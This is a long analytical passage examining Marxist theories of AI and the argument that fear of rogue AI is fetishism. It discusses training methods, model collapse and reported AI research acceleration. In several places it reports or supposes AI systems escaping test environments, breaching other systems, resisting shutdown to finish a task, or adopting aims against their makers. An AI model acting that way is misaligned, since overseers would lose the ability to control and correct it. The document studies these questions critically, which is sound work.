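In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli based a theory of AI on Babbage's idea that a machine copies an existing division of labor. His main example is the production of logarithm tables that the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organized in the 1790s. De Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labor and decided to manufacture logarithms as others manufactured pins. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a slightly larger group worked out the starting values, and sixty to eighty people did the rest by addition and subtraction, the only arithmetic most of them knew.

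The method of differences made this possible. Take the formula *x*² + *x* + 41:

| *x* | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, so a person can find the next value without squaring anything. They add 2 to 8 to get 10, then add 10 to 61 to get 71. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do these additions with gearwheels. The theory fits the engine almost perfectly, because the engine took over the lowest job in de Prony's workshop and did it in much the same way.

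Pasquinelli's next major case is the Perceptron, the neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. It multiplies each input *xᵢ* (for example, whether a spot on a card is dark) by a weight *wᵢ* and answers "yes" if

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule raises or lowers the weights of the inputs that were active. In a 1958 demonstration, a computer running the program learned in about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

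No workshop had ever sorted cards by adding up weights, so Pasquinelli looks for the Perceptron's model in psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, in which Rosenblatt had trained. Psychologists had long combined many test scores into a few numbers to rank pupils, soldiers and workers, and Rosenblatt applied related mathematics to pictures. This is a plausible history of the mathematics, but the connection with labor is much looser than in Babbage's case. De Prony's clerks performed the steps that Babbage's engine took over, whereas people gave the Perceptron the right answers and training produced its weights.

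The connection is even weaker for language models. Pasquinelli calls machine learning "the automation of automation", because the training process does the design work that inventors used to do by studying a workshop. If so, inventors no longer need a workshop to copy. A model that translates Portuguese into Russian learned from what translators produced, and doesn't have to divide the job the way a translation office would. The theory helps explain which tasks companies automate and why the necessary records exist, but it explains less about the methods inside the model.

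### The lecture of November 2025

Pasquinelli's book won the Deutscher Memorial Prize for Marxist writing, and he gave the prize lecture in London on November 7, 2025. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) now treats the labor theory as one of four kinds of theory that a full account would have to combine. Standpoint theories explain automation by social conflict, as when Marx traced inventions to employers' fear of strikes. Labor theories explain a machine's design by the organization of work. Metric theories start from measurement, since an employer who has timed or graded every task has already partly specified a machine that could do the work. Value theories hold that capital selects the techniques that raise profits, and they usually leave questions of design to engineers.

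The standpoint theories owe most to the workerists. In an earlier version, Pasquinelli's *Theories of Automation* (2024) extended the line from the Luddites to delivery riders who resist the algorithms that manage them. All four kinds of theory explain why people build certain machines. For example, a value theory could explain why a company buys a booking agent, and a labor theory could explain why the agent takes over certain tasks, but neither would predict what the agent will do when a manager blocks it.

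The lecture also proposes two measures, the token and the vector. A token is the unit companies use to meter a model's text and charge for it. A vector is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token's relations to other tokens. Pasquinelli treats tokens as units of automated work and observes that people must now buy them to do their jobs, so workers pay to automate part of their own work.

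But a token is a poor measure of labor in Marx's sense. Twenty tokens from a sentence that took a novelist a morning count the same as twenty from a warranty notice. The lecture's measure of "vector capital" doesn't measure the amount of labor either. It is the ratio of a model's parameters to the size of its dataset, which Pasquinelli describes as an index of how living labor turns into dead labor. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text has a ratio of 1 to 20. So does one with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, although the larger model's text took about ten times as much writing.

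Pasquinelli leaves machine agency aside, dismissing arguments over whether AI is "truly intelligent" as trite. When he concludes that automation is "never autonomous", he means that it always needs new input from society and living labor.

### Crawford, Steinhoff, Dean and the cyberzombie

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an extractive industry. She begins at a lithium mine in Nevada and moves on to an Amazon warehouse and the collections of photographs and text that companies gather without asking. She wants readers to see AI as a supply chain rather than the mind in a cloud that advertising shows them. She and Alexander Campolo had earlier called the awe around such systems "enchanted determinism". Crawford comes close to denying machine agency outright. She writes that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and that such systems are not autonomous and can discern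 nothing without extensive training or preset rules. The remark about training is true, but it describes how a system gets its abilities, and it would be equally true of a system that used them for some purpose of its own.

In a related argument, the geographer Richard Kirk writes that AI is mistaken for an independent force, although current systems function only by exploiting human labor, much of it hidden and badly paid. His claim that AI depends on workers is compatible with almost any view of what an AI might try to do.

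James Steinhoff, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, interviewed people in the AI industry for *Automation and Autonomy* (2021). He found them firmly under capital's control, although Virno's successors had expected this sort of worker to slip out of it. He argued that what looked like growing autonomy was growing automation. Marx wrote in the Fragment that capital absorbs society's knowledge and skill. Frederick Taylor's managers did this by watching workers and writing down rules. Machine learning can often do it from examples of finished work, without written rules, so capital can also absorb skills that workers can't put into words.

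Steinhoff's account of absorption leaves open the question of machine agency. In their essay for New Proposals, Kjøsen and Steinhoff complain that Marxists and transhumanists, who expect technology to carry minds beyond their human form, usually discuss each other only to criticize. They think both groups would gain from working together, which suggests that they have not ruled out artificial minds in advance.

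In her remarks about Claude's indifference, Dean does deny agency to current chatbots, at least, but most of *AI is Capital* is about strategy. She cites the journalist Karen Hao's figure that opposition held up more than $100 billion worth of data centers in 2025. If computing power stays scarce, its price rises, and some firms already find AI more expensive than workers. Dean compares holding up data centers to smashing the conveyor belts on an assembly line. The strategy depends only on the ownership claim, so it would make just as much sense if Claude were not indifferent.

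Another recent coinage, "cyberzombie", describes an AI system as a digital body animated by dead mental labor. On this account, the system's thinking only seems autonomous, and past work dominates the living through it, as Marx said of capital in general. The image itself is less clear about the machine's independence, because the zombie of Haitian tradition works for the sorcerer who raised it, while the zombies of American films since 1968 don't work for anybody.

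### Whose labor goes into each stage

Each of the three training stages (text, ratings and scored tasks) takes in a different kind of work.

Most of the people who wrote the training text were not working for an AI company, and many were not working at all. Suppose a company trains a model on ten trillion words, which people wrote at 500 words an hour. Writing them took 20 billion hours, or ten million working years. In Marx's theory, though, a thing is worth the labor needed to reproduce it now, and anyone can copy a file in moments. The largest human contribution to the model therefore adds almost nothing to its value. Pasquinelli avoids this difficulty by treating much of AI companies' income as rent, the payment people can demand for a scarce resource they control, even if they didn't make it. Describing AI as stored-up labor thus helps explain where it came from and who deserves a share,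 but it hardly measures AI's value in Marx's sense.

The raters are easier to classify, because somebody hires them. *Time* reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for a safety filter. Other workers compare pairs of answers. If a second model gives answers A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

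1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a worker prefers the first is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match the workers' choices as closely as possible. The second model can then score millions of answers that no worker has seen. This is a nearly pure case of Alquati's valorizing information, since the workers' small judgments become part of the equipment.

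The last group consists of programmers, mathematicians and other specialists who write problems and the programs that check the answers. They may be well paid, and their work is closer to a manager's than a clerk's. In the terms the American Marxist Harry Braverman used in 1974, managers take over "conception" and leave workers with "execution". *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) recommends these terms to designers of workplace software. The specialists conceive the goal and the test but leave the model to work out the method, which Taylor would never have left to a worker.

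### A strategy that no worker showed

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and two pass the tests. One common method scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the group's average, 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to do what it did in the failed ones. This works even if no person has solved the problem or read the attempts.

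In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that went straight from predicting text to this kind of training. Its score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. A Marxist could fairly reply that the text it was first trained on already included many examples of people checking their work. That reply fails for AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, because it learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without using any human games.

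The builders' labor is objectified in the rules, the learning program and the definition of success, and in software training, in the tests. Both cases also depend on the labor of the people who produced the chips and electricity. But it is hard to find anybody whose work is objectified in the strategy itself. In Alquati's account, the machinery absorbed micro-decisions made by the worker, whereas here the model absorbs the results of its own attempts after the test sorts them.

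Marx's theory has a place for strategies that emerge from training. He wrote that natural forces such as steam and water cost the capitalist nothing, though using them requires expensive equipment. Such a strategy could count as a similar free gift. On this view, the theory of value is intact but doesn't explain the strategy. If developers run the same training twice from different random starting numbers, the two models may end up with different methods. The labor behind them would be the same, so it could not explain the difference.

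By 2026 this mattered commercially. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software projects that would take a person months or even years, including a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote with almost no help. The results of these projects were easy to check, as one would expect if the models had learned much of their skill from scored tasks. People's earlier work was still important, since programmers had spent decades writing compilers and tests for them.

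Companies give such models leeway to benefit from their adaptability, as some managers do with workers. Qin and Cheon recall Andrew Friedman's distinction between "direct control", in which managers treat workers as though they were machines, and "responsible autonomy", in which they give workers some freedom to adapt. That freedom worries managers because they never fully control a worker's will. A machine that finds its own methods is also adaptable, but managers would need evidence about its behavior to know whether it should worry them in the same way.

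### Model collapse

Pasquinelli bases his claim that automation always depends on living labor partly on model collapse, the decline of models trained on earlier models' output. Ivashchuk also cited this effect, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. After several generations of such training, their model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

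The cause is mostly a matter of sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model that has learned this produces a thousand words for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word never appears is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If it doesn't appear, neither the successor nor any later model can learn it. Rare words and facts disappear first, and the text becomes steadily more uniform.

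Model collapse requires each generation to learn only from the one before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when developers kept the original text and added the new output to it. In their simplest mathematical case, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting level if the data accumulate.

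Scoring the answers changes the outcome further. If a model gets one problem in ten right and its successor trains on all its answers, nine-tenths of that training data is wrong. If a checking program that someone wrote first discards the wrong answers, the successor trains only on correct ones and can outperform the original model, even though it is still learning from model output.

In the lecture, Pasquinelli went beyond the laboratory result. He said that model collapse was making language models' output less and less consistent, and that the social order of AI had "entered a phase of decline". His claim about the models was wrong. Within a year, AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and an outside study found that one leading company's models were improving faster than before.

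### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns well-defined tasks, though AP (2026) reported it simply as faster development.

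The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice.

The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up is harder to see in public models alone, because the fastest recent progress is in models Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR thinks AI is the main cause. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from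 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Even the low end of the range is hard to reconcile with models in decline. Someone who still expected collapse could answer that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where programs that check those answers protect the training data, and that the models' prose might be losing variety unnoticed. That is possible, but it is a much smaller claim than the lecture's.

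The claim of lasting dependence on living labor comes out better. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress beside computing power, so doubling overall progress requires finding them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor *L* and computing power for experiments *K*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

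√(*L* × *K*).

With *K* unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

In this formula, AI's work counts as labor. Marx would have classed it as machinery, but the arithmetic is the same either way. People are still needed after a tenfold gain. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time, researchers finish 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so a tenfold gain requires *f* to be 0.9. People do the remaining tenth, and nothing gets finished without it. Pasquinelli could fairly say that the process still depends on living labor. He could not infer that it always will, because the human share has been shrinking and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further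 acceleration over the next year.

Under the same formula, if Dean's campaign against data centers halved the computing power available for experiments, the rate of discovery would fall by roughly 29 percent. Anthropic would need twice as much research labor to make up for that, and it would probably get most of it from Claude.

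## The argument that fear of rogue AI is fetishism, 2023–2026

Writers who describe AI as accumulated labor often argue that the power people fear in AI belongs to capital, and that attributing it to the machine is the mistake Marx called fetishism. Most of them were responding to the public warnings about AI that followed the release of ChatGPT, but the best summary of their case came slightly earlier. In March 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism."

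In *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* (2021), a transcript published on a blog, Chiang asks how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people would worry much less, because they mostly fear that companies will use the technology to cut jobs. He adds that some technology would still be harmful, but people could weigh its merits and drawbacks without having to consider how corporations would use it.

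Chiang's Denmark still has private companies, so it tests the effect of a safety net more than that of ending capitalism. But the example helps sort fears about AI. A translator who expects an agency to replace her with a language model would have much less to fear there. A hospital manager who suspects that a scheduling agent will get around her instructions would have nearly as much reason to worry, though a hospital under less pressure to save money might test the agent for longer.

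Chiang also argued, in a *New Yorker* essay from the same period, that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better programs, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions (the essay is described in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). METR's estimate that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI's own help makes that essay less convincing than it was in 2021, but it doesn't affect his remark about capitalism.

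### Two missing persons

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer quote Chiang's remark in *Why We Fear AI* and build the fullest version of the argument on it. They begin with the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings a broom to life to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Oil wells and refineries now seem equally unstoppable, although people operate every one of them. The chief executive of an oil company decides how much to pump, but one who accepted lower profits would soon be replaced by someone who didn't. They write that an oil well can extract oil as a piece of technology but must extract it as capital. The will to keep pumping therefore belongs to the position, not the person who holds it. Following the cultural critic Mark Fisher, they argue that people cannot really imagine a will that belongs to nobody, so they keep looking for the person in charge.

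Blix and Glimmer find a parallel in a paper on language models by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues. When a dinner guest asks whether someone can pass the salt, the listener hears a request rather than a question about ability, because understanding speech involves guessing what the speaker wants. People make the same guesses about a chatbot's sentences even when they believe that no one wrote them. Blix and Glimmer argue that people then merge the missing owner of the will with the missing author of the text, and imagine a single mind that speaks through the machine and wants what capital wants.

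### Paper clips and profits

Blix and Glimmer's main evidence is a story about paper clips that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, the makers of a superintelligent AI give it the sole goal of making paper clips, without foreseeing that it will turn most of the Earth, including them, into paper clips. Blix and Glimmer read this as the sorcerer's apprentice story set in a factory. In their view, it describes production for limitless profit but blames the machine's intelligence, even though company boards already pursue the same goal.

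The resemblance is real, but a company would behave differently in one important respect. Suppose a paper clip costs 1 cent to make, and a monopolist who offers *Q* billion clips a year can sell them at 5 − *Q* cents each. The annual profit, in billions of cents, is

*Q*(5 − *Q*) − *Q* = 4*Q* − *Q*².

The company earns the most, $40 million, at 2 billion clips, and earns nothing at 4 billion. The owner would stop at 2 billion and invest the profit in staplers. The AI in the story keeps making clips after its last customer is dead. In Marx's terms, capital makes clips as a means to more money, while the AI's goal is the clips themselves.

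Blix and Glimmer could answthat the important part of the paperclip story is the limitless production, whatever the machine makes. But the story also works without a company in it. If a monastery asked such a machine to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, the machine would still have a use for every computer on Earth and a reason to prevent the monks from switching it off. Bostrom's point was that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, and that most goals leave no room for people if a system pursues them without limit. Capitalism matters to the separate question of how likely anyone is to build such a machine in a hurry.

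### Enchanted determinism and the twins

The sociologist John Bellamy Foster wrote *The Fetishism of AI* (2026) for Monthly Review, the American socialist magazine he edits. He bases much of it on Kate Crawford's idea of enchanted determinism. In her account, people see AI systems as enchanted, meaning beyond the known world, and also as deterministic, meaning able to find patterns that apply to daily life with certainty. This attitude can be a hope that AI will solve every problem or a fear that it is the greatest peril, and she calls the two "metaphysical twins". She thinks both distract people from asking whom the systems serve and how they harm the planet.

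Foster mainly attacks the belief that nobody can stop the expansion of AI. He reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, up from $360 billion in 2025, and argues that the expansion looks unstoppable only because people mistake an investment decision for a law of technology. He argues this well, but he never asks whether any particular system has acted against its owners' wishes. Toward the end, he predicts that AI systems will consume themselves, driven partly by "their own inner technological logic". No owner wants that, so Foster is attributing to the machines a tendency of their own. He bases the prediction on model collapse, which makes it a factual claim, but a weak one because developers know how to avoid the collapse.

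In *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, the art historian T. J. Demos (2026) describes AI's optimists and pessimists as a "boomer-doomer dialectic" and lists AI superintelligence among the "hallucinated villains" of right-wing politics. Yet Demos also writes that the disagreement between the two camps may decide humanity's fate, which is hard to reconcile with treating superintelligence as a hallucination.

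An assumption isn't refuted by the fact that both the hopeful and the fearful share it. In 1945 some people expected atomic energy to abolish poverty and others expected it to destroy civilization, and both groups were right that the atomic nucleus held an enormous amount of energy. Determinism is also a poor label for the fearful view, because people who warn of rogue AI usually complain that developers cannot predict what their systems will do.

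### The argument in seven steps

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The only will machines have today is the one they acquire as capital, because their owners must run them for profit or be replaced.
2. This will belongs to nobody in particular. People find that almost impossible to imagine, so they look for somebody behind it.
3. People also look for an author behind any fluent text, including a machine's.
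4. Machines that companies own as capital now produce fluent text, so people imagine one mind behind both the text and the pursuit of profit.
5. The rogue AI of the stories is this imagined mind, which is why it wants more and more of something and does not care who gets hurt.
6. Fear of rogue AI is therefore fear of capital, misdirected at a machine.
7. Therefore no machine is going to pursue goals of its own against people.

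Blix and Glimmer supply the first six steps, but they word their argument more cautiously than this list does. They call their thesis a suspicion about what speculation on superintelligence "often" is, and they say AI must also be studied as a tool with properties of its own. They come closest to the seventh step when they say the paperclip story identifies the wrong culprit.

Steps 2 to 6 explain why people believe in rogue AI, and step 7 is the claim that this belief is false. Only step 1, a claim about machines, could support step 7. If machines really have no will except capital's, step 7 is true of today's machines whatever people imagine about them, and steps 2 to 6 add no support. If some machine does pursue an aim that neither capital nor anyone else gave it, step 1 is false, and an explanation of why people believe in rogue AI can't change that.

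The psychological steps are plausible but probably incomplete, because people may have several reasons to dread a servant that does not stop. Goethe wrote "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in 1797 in Weimar, a small court town with hardly any industry. Soviet writers also imagined machines that escaped their makers, including Ilyenkov in his story of the Black Box. He lived under a state plan, which had its own impersonal pressures, but not under the pressure of profit that step 6 requires.

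### What an explanation of a fear can prove

Suppose, though, that steps 1 to 6 are entirely correct about where the fear comes from. Probability theory gives a simple rule for how much the fear should then count as evidence. The odds that the danger is real, once someone learns that people fear it, are

odds before × P(fear | danger real) / P(fear | danger not real).

The vertical bar means "given that". If capitalism would be just as likely to make people fear rogue AI whether or not the danger existed, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Someone who put the odds at 1 to 9 before hearing about the fear should leave them at 1 to 9. The explanation shows that widespread fear is no reason to believe in the danger, although newspapers often treat it as one. It also gives no reason to think the danger is less likely, and a person would have to examine the machines themselves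 to move the odds in either direction.

In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (June 2026), the critic Vinícius Portella finds "misplaced class anxiety" in films about rebellious robots. Portella also gives a factual reason for dismissing a runaway AI, arguing that language models cannot reason in any meaningful sense and have begun to show diminishing returns. This is the right sort of reason, but it was out of date by October, when OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

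Portella also worries that automated systems might take over without "ever waking up" and produce a hell on autopilot. Taking this possibility seriously means accepting much of the case for worrying about rogue AI, because that case does not require a conscious machine.

### Marx's concept as a test

Fetishism credits a thing with a power that comes from relations between people. We can therefore test a sentence about AI by asking whether it would still be true if those relations changed and the machine stayed the same.

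"AI will take your job" is an example of fetishism because it attributes an employer's choice to software. Suppose a language model takes over a quarter of the work in an office where 100 people each work 40 hours a week. Of the 4,000 hours, 3,000 remain. The owner can dismiss 25 people, or let all 100 work 30 hours for the same pay. The model does the same work in both cases. "Superintelligence is coming whether we like it or not" is also fetishistic, because it presents the investment plans of a few companies as a fact of nature. So is much of the talk about what AI "needs", such as another power station.

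"The agent left its test environment" passes the test. Catherine Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments and breached other systems. An investigator can check such a report against the computer's records. If a workers' council had owned the agent and run it on the same instructions, the records would be the same. The report may still be misleading, for instance if somebody had told the agent to break out, but that would be an ordinary mistake, which more investigation can correct.

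Some warnings about rogue AI do fit the charge of fetishism. The claim that "a superior intelligence will naturally want to rule us" takes a relation people know from their own societies, such as that between master and servant or between competitors, and treats it as part of intelligence itself. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a good deal of this in the academic literature. They searched two large databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk and found 233. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they read 81 closely. Many described a contest between humans and machines. Others tied the danger to AI becoming conscious, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of the large technology companies.

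This is a fair complaint about those papers, but it does not apply to a prediction such as "an agent that has to finish a task may resist being switched off, because it cannot finish the task if it is off." That prediction concerns how a certain kind of system will behave under conditions that experimenters can set up, not the nature of intelligence. Bareis and colleagues hold that the futures in their sample can be neither proved nor disproved. That may be true of human extinction, but claims about what an agent did last July can be checked.

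### Who gains from the fear

The fetishism argument has a more defensible version that does not depend on step 7. On this version, talk of rogue AI does harm even if some of it is true, because it moves blame from companies to machines, and the companies profit.

They can profit in several ways. Blix and Glimmer point out that a product that might destroy humanity must be very powerful, which makes the danger a strange but good sales pitch to customers who want power, especially armies. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference of venture capitalists that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us". Complaints about surveillance, discrimination or the electricity bill also look petty if human survival is at stake. Blix and Glimmer think marketing is only part of the explanation, because it does not account for the story's appeal to people with nothing to sell.

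Blame can also shift after a particular event. Foster reports that the American military used Claude in its war on Iran, and that in the first 24 hours the system helped produce as many as a thousand prioritized targets, along with automated legal justifications. If one of those targets was a school, the officers who approved the list could deflect blame by saying the AI chose it. FirstEnergy's spokesman used the same tactic when he blamed the 2003 blackout on the movements of electricity.

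These are good reasons to distrust companies that describe their own products as dangerous, but the companies are not the only ones who benefit from the fear. A manufacturer that has publicly said its system might escape control will find it hard to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen it. Bareis and colleagues also give an example in which fear of future machines nearly led to a law holding firms responsible, which counts against their own complaint about distraction. California's bill SB 1047, which they describe as alarmist, would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

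Describing an AI as only a tool that does what its user wants is as useful to a company as describing it as an agent, because it makes whatever goes wrong the user's fault. Marx's joke about Bill Sikes, who blames his knife for a cut throat, shows that blaming the tool is absurd, but that conclusion also suits the knife's maker. A firm can blame the machine or the customer as the occasion requires, and one has to know how the system behaved to tell which excuse is false.

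Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Anthropic's warning about loss of control seriously, but should not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. One can accept this position without first deciding whether the warning is self-serving, since it could be both self-serving and correct.

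### The *Qiushi* essay and Foster's China

If fear of rogue AI comes from American companies' marketing and from life under capital, members of a ruling Communist Party should be less likely to have it, and Foster suggests as much. He contrasts the American pursuit of a godlike superintelligence with China's use of AI in factories, hospitals and public services. He praises Chinese rules that require companies to label deepfakes, register their algorithms with the state and sample their training data for discriminatory content. He admits contradictions, including heavy use of robots that displaces workers, but concludes that the Chinese controls "hold out hope for a more rational social approach".

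For a time, Chinese officials responded much as his argument would predict. In September 2026, after a week of alarming statements from Silicon Valley, they dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that an essay the minister of state security published that weekend did not mention human extinction. His first concern was that deepfakes and influence campaigns would damage social stability. Rao (2026) adds in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister's six risks included a threat to the security of the political regime.

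On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* (Seeking Truth), the Party's theory journal, printed an essay on AI governance signed Qing Yuan. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan describes a "more alarming" risk. Frontier models, Qing Yuan writes, already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, possibly to the point of threatening human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter version that kept this passage word for word.

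According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called Qing Yuan's essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Qing Yuan gives no details of the signs that models are escaping, so the essay is poor evidence that they are.

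The essay is better evidence about the fear, because Qing Yuan has no AI product to sell to venture capitalists and does not use the danger to distract anyone from ownership. Right after the warning, Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87 percent of large models and attract 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, and complains that poorer countries have little say in the rules. Later, Qing Yuan attacks export controls. An author can evidently worry both about who owns the machines and about what the machines might do. Qing Yuan ends by urging the world to master AI like a "thousand-li horse", the legendary steed that covers some 300 miles in a day. That comparison is odd for anyone who thinks a means of production cannot have goals of its own, because a horse has them.

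A defender of the fetishism charge can explain the *Qiushi* essay by its author's circumstances. China has large private AI companies and markets, so its writers may have the same experience of capital as everyone else. They also read American warnings, and a party that prizes control has its own reasons to fear losing it. All of this may be true, but like step 6's explanation of everyone else's fear, it doesn't show whether the warning is true. It is also hard to see why the same sentence would be a reasonable precaution in China and fetishism in California. But if it is fetishism in both places, the governance Foster admires has not freed its own theorists from it.

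Foster published his article before the essay appeared, so he could not have taken it into account. He might not find the essay very awkward in practice, because he writes sympathetically of the demand to "pause" AI development until people can determine its dangers. The open letter of March 2023 asked for much the same thing, but Qing Yuan does not.

Chinese Marxists do not agree among themselves either. In a 2026 article from the journal *Marxist Philosophy*, available in English in Cowhig (2026), *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, the philosopher Wang Weiguang argues that human thought is a product of social practice and differs in essence from artificial intelligence. Wang also argues that since humanity can create AI through its labor, it can surely control it too, but being able to create something does not guarantee being able to control it.

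## Whether being made from social labor rules out having goals

The fetishism argument rests on the claim that machines have no will except the one they acquire as capital. Marxists often treat this claim as a consequence of what AI is: people made it out of other people's work, so any purpose in it must be somebody's purpose. But "AI is a product of social labor" does not imply "AI has no goals of its own" without a further premise. There are three plausible candidates:

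- Origin: people put everything into the machine that is there, including any aims.
- Ownership: whatever a person owns and uses serves that person's ends.
- Lack: a machine has no needs, no living body and nothing at stake, so its goals exist only in people's descriptions of it.

### The argument from origin

"People put it there" can mean that people caused a goal or that they chose it. Makers can cause a goal without choosing it, so the argument needs a reason to infer the choice from the cause. Marx's account of workers shows how unsafe that inference is.

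In chapter 6 of *Capital*, Marx says the value of labor power, the capacity to work that an employer buys, includes the labor that went into the worker's food and housing, into raising the children who will replace the worker, and into any special training. Suppose teachers and others spend 9,000 hours training an engineer, who then works 300 days a year for 30 years. Spread over those 9,000 working days, the training adds one hour to the value of each day's labor power. A machine passes on its value in the same way. Marx adds that the extent of workers' "so-called necessary wants" is also a product of history and depends on the conditions in which their class formed. He never suggests that this makes the wants someone else's. The engineer owes her skills and many of her tastes to other people's work, but she may still use those skills to organize a strike against her employer.

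A defender can reply that teachers work on a child who already wants food and company, whereas a machine wants nothing when its builders start. Bred animals are a closer case, because breeding itself changes what they want. Marx describes farm animals as the result of gradual change over many generations, under human supervision and through human labor. Shepherds bred border collies to gather sheep, and a collie without sheep may try to round up children or chase cars. No breeder wanted a dog that chases cars, but the habit comes from the same urge that breeders worked to strengthen. The comparison with machines is still imperfect, because dog breeding began with wolves, which already had wants of their own.

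In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the year 2401 and plans to spend four centuries asleep in a refrigerated capsule. A capsule in a fixed building couldn't get out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway there, so the sleeper puts it inside a giant robot that can search for energy and avoid danger. Because nobody can foresee what will happen over four centuries, the robot has to make its own plans and set its own intermediate goals. It must also judge when to form alliances, since other people have built similar robots that compete for the same energy. Then another robot persuades it to give up its mission for a different one. All its preferences derive from those the sleeper gave it, yet it now works against the sleeper and follows aims "partly of its own devising".

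The imaginary robot shows that the argument from origin is invalid, because people designed all of it and it still ends up with an aim that none of them chose. The robot is not evidence that any existing machine has a goal of its own. A defender of the argument could insist that the new aim is not really the robot's, since engineers gave it the capacity for persuasion. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and replies that natural selection built people as machines for preserving their genes, so by the same reasoning no person's thoughts or aims would be their own either.

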